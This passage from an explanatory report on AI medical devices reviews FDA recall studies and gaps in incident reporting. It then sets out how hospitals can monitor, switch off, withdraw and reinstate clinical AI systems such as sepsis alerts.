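| Timing | 43% of recalls within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall | Not reported |

All three studies drew on FDA's list of AI devices, so they largely describe the same products. Their coverage ends in 2024, and the list had grown to more than 1,247 devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Many of the newest devices have not been in use long enough for their problems to appear.

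The early recalls are a good reason to monitor a new device most closely in its first year. Lee and colleagues estimate that the share of recalls in that year is about double the share for all devices that reached the market by the same route, 510(k), which does not require a trial in patients. When their study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

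In both counts, recalls were associated with missing clinical evidence. In the data from Ren and colleagues, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other features, the difference was smaller. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with wide and overlapping margins of error. A hospital can reasonably treat missing evidence as a warning sign, but these studies do not prove that a trial would have prevented the recalls.

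Many of the recalls may have little to do with AI. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of the stand-alone software. Chen and colleagues found software-related causes in 75 of 162 recalls (46%), mostly faults in the original design. Manufacturers attributed only seven recalls to software changes, although they were still investigating another 37.

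It is also unclear how often the problem comes from the way people use the device. Ren and colleagues conclude that use-related problems triggered recalls most often, but their data show only that 12 of the 43 recalled devices had such a problem on record. Manufacturers gave FDA "use error" as the cause of two of 162 recalls. A manufacturer may record a confusing screen as a design fault, while the nurse who misread it reports a problem with use.

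### Why incident reports miss gradual decline

American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Every report lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional. Without the date and location, an investigator cannot tell whether a fault followed a software update or affects only one hospital.

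Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of reports, but in their table the four largest product categories add up to 82%. Either way, most AI devices have few reports or none. This may mean that they are safe, that hardly anyone uses them, or that nobody recognised their errors. The database does not record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

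Each report must also fit one of three types: malfunction, injury or death. The relatives who reported the database's two deaths did not attribute them to the device. Dataset shift fits none of the three types well. If a model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% over two years, each missed patient looks like an ordinary diagnostic error, and there is no single event to report. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, call this "silent failure" and argue for continuous monitoring with set standards for detecting and responding to decline.

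Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. A hospital that relies on public reports may get no warning before a recall.

### Who monitors, and who can stop the system

Raz and colleagues describe the checking of AI after deployment as "inconsistent and underdeveloped", though they don't estimate how many hospitals do it. They report that hospitals often have to write their own procedures, and that doctors end up testing the AI's quality, finding out where it is good enough and where it raises too many alerts. This can work in a hospital with keen specialists and spare time, but a small hospital with neither may have nobody checking the alert rate.

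Monitoring achieves little if the hospital cannot act on the results. Some systems run on the vendor's computers, where only the vendor can change the threshold, restore an old version or switch off the model. Suppose a vendor updates its X-ray triage software overnight, and the new version puts collapsed lungs at the bottom of the list. A radiologist notices at three in the morning, but the vendor's support line opens at nine. If the department has its own switch to return the list to order of arrival, she can limit the harm immediately instead of going through the X-rays by hand for six hours.

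Before signing the contract, a hospital should secure a way to disconnect the system locally, notice of every update, access to the previous version for a set period, and enough data to keep its own charts of the system's performance. It should also test the disconnection, because hiding a recommendation on the screen does not stop a pump that receives the same recommendation directly.

### Withdrawing a system

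A nurse at the bedside can stop the system for one patient, but withdrawing it from a hospital affects everyone who has come to depend on it. The hospital should name the people who can order a withdrawal and make sure one of them is always on duty. The manager who bought the system should not be able to veto the order.

How quickly the hospital can act depends on its fallback capacity. Replacing the sepsis alerts with checks of all 400 patients twice a day, at three minutes per check, would take nurses 40 extra hours a day. Checking only the 100 patients at highest risk would take ten. The hospital has to choose between these options in advance and find the staff, who may need practice if they have relied on the alerts for years.

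Staff on every shift need to know when the alerts stopped, why, and what to do instead. The IT department should also remove old risk scores from patients' records. A doctor who sees "sepsis risk: low" on the screen may not realise that the score is from yesterday, or that it came from the faulty version.

The hospital then has to find the patients the fault has already affected. Suppose the laboratory connection failed on 1 March and the alerts stopped on 15 March. Patients who should have had an alert between those dates but did not are the most urgent group. If the hospital has stored the inputs and version numbers, it can correct the data, run the model again and produce a list for doctors to review. Some of those patients will have gone home, so somebody must telephone them. The hospital should also tell the manufacturer, because other hospitals may have the same fault.

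Sometimes a partial withdrawal is enough. Utah removed two drugs from the list of those its prescribing AI may renew and let the rest of the pilot continue. A hospital could stop using an image reader for one type of scanner, provided the software can reliably identify the scanner.

The hospital should also put the conditions for return in writing beforehand. For the sepsis alerts, it might require that engineers have found and corrected the cause, that the model has run silently for two weeks within its limits, and that a doctor has reviewed a sample of patients with and without alerts. The alerts could then return to one ward at a time. If the patients have changed, as they had at Michigan, the hospital needs evidence that the model works for its current patients, and a settled alert rate is not enough. If nobody can provide that evidence by a set date, the hospital should retire the model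 and keep its records for later investigations.
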